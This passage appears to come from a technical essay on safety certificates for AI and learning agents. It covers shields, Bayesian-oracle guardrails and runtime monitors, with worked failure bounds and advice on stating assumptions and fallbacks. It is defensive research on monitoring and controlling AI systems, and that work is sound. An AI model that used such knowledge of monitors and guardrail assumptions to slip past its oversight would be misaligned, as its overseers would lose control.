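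The theorem behind this shield is much weaker than the experiments might suggest. If the prediction errors stay within their margin with probability $1-\delta$, the theorem bounds the long-run rate of violations by $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 0.12. Kwon and colleagues name "false confidence" as a main risk, since people may trust the guarantee where its assumptions fail.

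### Shields that relearn their model

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) connects shielding to interval models. The program counts transitions as the agent learns, and every 1,000 episodes it recomputes the intervals and builds a new shield. Whenever possible, the shield allows only actions from which the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, even in the worst case.

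In the hardest task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The learned shield reduced this to 3.9%, slightly better than the 4.5% for a shield built from the true probabilities. But the agent with the learned shield earned an average reward of 8.27, less than half of the 19.86 it earned with the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, cautious shields didn't always make the final policy safer, because they kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

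Brorholt and colleagues assume an environment that doesn't change, so "adaptive" here means adjusting to how much is known about it. The counts accumulate throughout training, so if the environment did change, old data would outweigh new data for a long time afterward, as it would with linearly updating intervals that have no cap.

### Keeping part of a certificate

When a change affects only a known part of the world, the verifier may be able to keep part of its certificate. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) considers a robot that must go from one room to another without hitting a wall. Its certificate is a function $C$ on the robot's positions that starts at 1 or less and falls on average with each step until the robot reaches its target or a position where $C$ is very high. The probability that $C$ ever reaches a level $c$ is therefore at most $1/c$. In the original model, this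 guarantees success with probability at least 0.88.

Then something changes in a third room, such as a spill on the floor, and nobody knows how it affects the robot. If the lowest value of $C$ in that room is $c\ge1$, the robot enters it with probability at most $1/c$. Lutz and colleagues in effect count every entry as a failure, so the new guarantee is the smaller of 0.88 and $1-1/c$, which is 0.70 in their example. The calculation needs no new training. The argument doesn't depend on what happens in the room, so the guarantee holds even if the spill keeps spreading within it.

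The reclaimed guarantee lowers the overall failure bound when the third room may have changed. If there is a 0.05 chance that it has, and nothing is known about how the robot would then behave, the bound is $0.95\times0.12+0.05=0.164$. The reclaimed guarantee limits the failure probability after a change to 0.30, which lowers the overall bound to $0.95\times0.12+0.05\times0.30=0.129$. The method still needs the probabilities outside the room to be the same as before.

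### What proposals for verified AI assume

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of safety-critical AI should give quantitative guarantees based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They write that we should assume the distribution will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. One of their examples is a self-driving car with a good test record that becomes less safe as human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

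One proposal for modelling people is to give the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and to check the specification against each one. This leaves open whether each behaviour is a pedestrian's constant probability of stepping into the road or a way of reacting to what the car has done, and the bound can depend on which it is.

A common objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a model at least makes them explicit. These replies are sound, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a model that includes enough uncertainty may give a bound too loose to use. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate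 world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system can succeed by correcting its plan when something unexpected happens, whereas a verifier has to bound the unexpected events in advance.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that keeps many theories of the world and blocks an action if a plausible theory assigns it too high a probability of harm. They first assume that observations are independent draws from one constant distribution. After enough data, the true probability of harm is then no higher than the probability predicted by the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

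The second result drops that assumption. Each theory now describes a whole sequence of observations, so it can allow the probabilities to change. The guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least $\alpha$ times the combined plausibility of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the highest harm predicted by any theory it keeps is a valid bound.

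This protects against change only if the verifier has included the right change as a theory and set $\alpha$ low enough to keep it. Suppose a riveting machine has had a fault probability of 0.2 for 10,000 uses. The verifier gives constancy a prior probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among 20,000 theories, each with a jump to 0.8 at a different use. No log can rule out a jump at the next use. That theory has a prior of 0.0000025, so with $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.000000025. The guardrail then keeps the theory and bounds the next fault probability at 0.8, as it did at every earlier use. With $\alpha=0.0001$, it drops the theory unless a run of faults suggests that a jump has just occurred. The bound is then usually 0.2, but the verifier loses the guarantee if a jump is coming.

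The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows a similar trade-off. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was small and allowed frequent explosions when $\alpha$ was close to 1. The experiment doesn't test a changing world, because the reward distributions stayed constant within each episode and only the agent's choices made the data non-independent. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent, identically distributed data unrealistic and list excessive caution as an open problem.

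Later work has produced more practical certificates, but they still depend on the transition law. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from confidence intervals and proves it sound for a single unknown decision process. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs to bound the probability that a shielded AI agent reaches an unsafe state, whichever controller it uses. A developer can therefore replace the AI model without recomputing the bound, but the theorem assumes the same transition law for every controller. If a new model writes more persuasive emails and people answer them differently, the old logs may no longer describe the world. Better automated provers can make such certificates easier to produce, but they can't prove that the assumptions hold outside the model.

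### Choosing for each transition

The verifier should first check whether the choice of semantics matters, because fixed and changing probabilities give the same bound for many common questions. Where it does matter, the verifier can use different semantics for different parts of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend stronger models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for social behaviour.

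| Cause of the transition | Semantics | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants, sealed components | Fixed | A physical reason why neither use nor surroundings can alter the probability, and records from all expected conditions |
| Wear | Time-varying, with a drift limit | Tests of similar parts to the end of their life under the heaviest expected load |
| Weather and other outside conditions | Time-varying within a range | Long records from many places, with a margin for conditions not yet seen |
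| People who get used to the system | History-dependent | Trials of the policy to be deployed, long enough for habits to form, or a justified limit on how strongly people respond |
| Opponents | History-dependent | Limits on what they are able to do, whatever they have done so far |

Some causes fit more than one row. If a part wears faster under heavier use, its failure probability depends on its past use. The verifier can either use history-dependent probabilities or record the wear in the state.

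To calculate a bound for a mixed model, the verifier picks a value for each fixed parameter, runs the backward calculation taking the worst case over everything else, and repeats this for the other possible values. The worst result is the bound. This is practical with one or two fixed parameters, if the grid of values is fine enough and the verifier allows for the gaps between them.

For the delivery robot, the verifier can treat the brakes' failure probability as fixed while letting pedestrians react to the robot, which gives a bound of 0.014. Treating the brakes as history-dependent too would raise the bound to 0.20. Treating both as fixed, with the probability that a pedestrian steps out limited to the interval [0.05, 0.15] from early trials, would lower it to 0.005. That bound would be wrong once pedestrians learned to step out 40% of the time.

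A small amount of drift needn't ruin the bound. If the brakes' failure probability is constant during the tests but can rise by up to 0.01 before the crossing, the bound becomes

$$0.4\times\max_b\,(b+0.01)(1-b)^{10}\approx0.016.$$

The verifier can assume something between perfectly constant brakes and brakes that can become arbitrarily bad within an hour. This keeps most of the benefit of the tests if there is good evidence for the limit of 0.01. Rain could easily violate that limit, so the robot should test its brakes in the conditions in which it will drive.

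### What a certificate should state

A certificate should state its assumptions next to its bound, in terms that someone who knows the system can check. "Dynamic uncertainty" is too vague for this. For the robot, the certificate could state that the brakes' failure probability rises by at most 0.01 between the tests and the crossing, and that pedestrians step out with probability at most 0.4 whatever they have seen the robot do. It should also give the source of each number and, for each assumption, the bound that still holds if it fails. For example, if the brakes' failure probability rises by more than 0.01 but stays below 0.5, the bound is 0.20.

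*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) distinguishes three possible gaps: training may not have converged, the model may differ from the real dynamics, and the data may not cover all relevant states. It gives a separate result for each gap and requires all three results for deployment.

The period of validity has to account for both how long the assumptions will hold and how far ahead the calculation extends. In another task by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields computed over at most 75 steps allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. A shield computed over 100 steps prevented this. Bengio and colleagues note that a 0.1 chance of harm per action becomes about 0.93 over 25 actions, so a certificate must specify whether its bound covers one action or the whole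 period.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend certifying a system for a limited time and stopping it unless a new check succeeds. The certificate should also name events that end it early, such as a brake repair, a new route or an update to the robot's policy.

A monitor should watch the assumptions on which the bound depends most. For the robot, it should record brake failures on the road as well as in the depot, and how often pedestrians step out. Because a monitor takes time to detect a change, the certificate should state the smallest change the monitor can reliably detect and the harm that could occur before it does. Kwon and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the shield intervenes and when it fails. In their experiments, the shield's full safety check ran at between 7% and 29% of steps, depending on the task. A sudden rise above the usual rate could be an early sign of trouble.

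The fallback has to work when the main assumptions have failed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic isn't safe, and ask for a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If the delivery robot's monitor detects that its brakes have become unreliable, the fallback can't be "brake and wait for help". A better fallback would cut the motor and let a separate mechanical brake stop the wheels. That brake needs its own tests and certificate.
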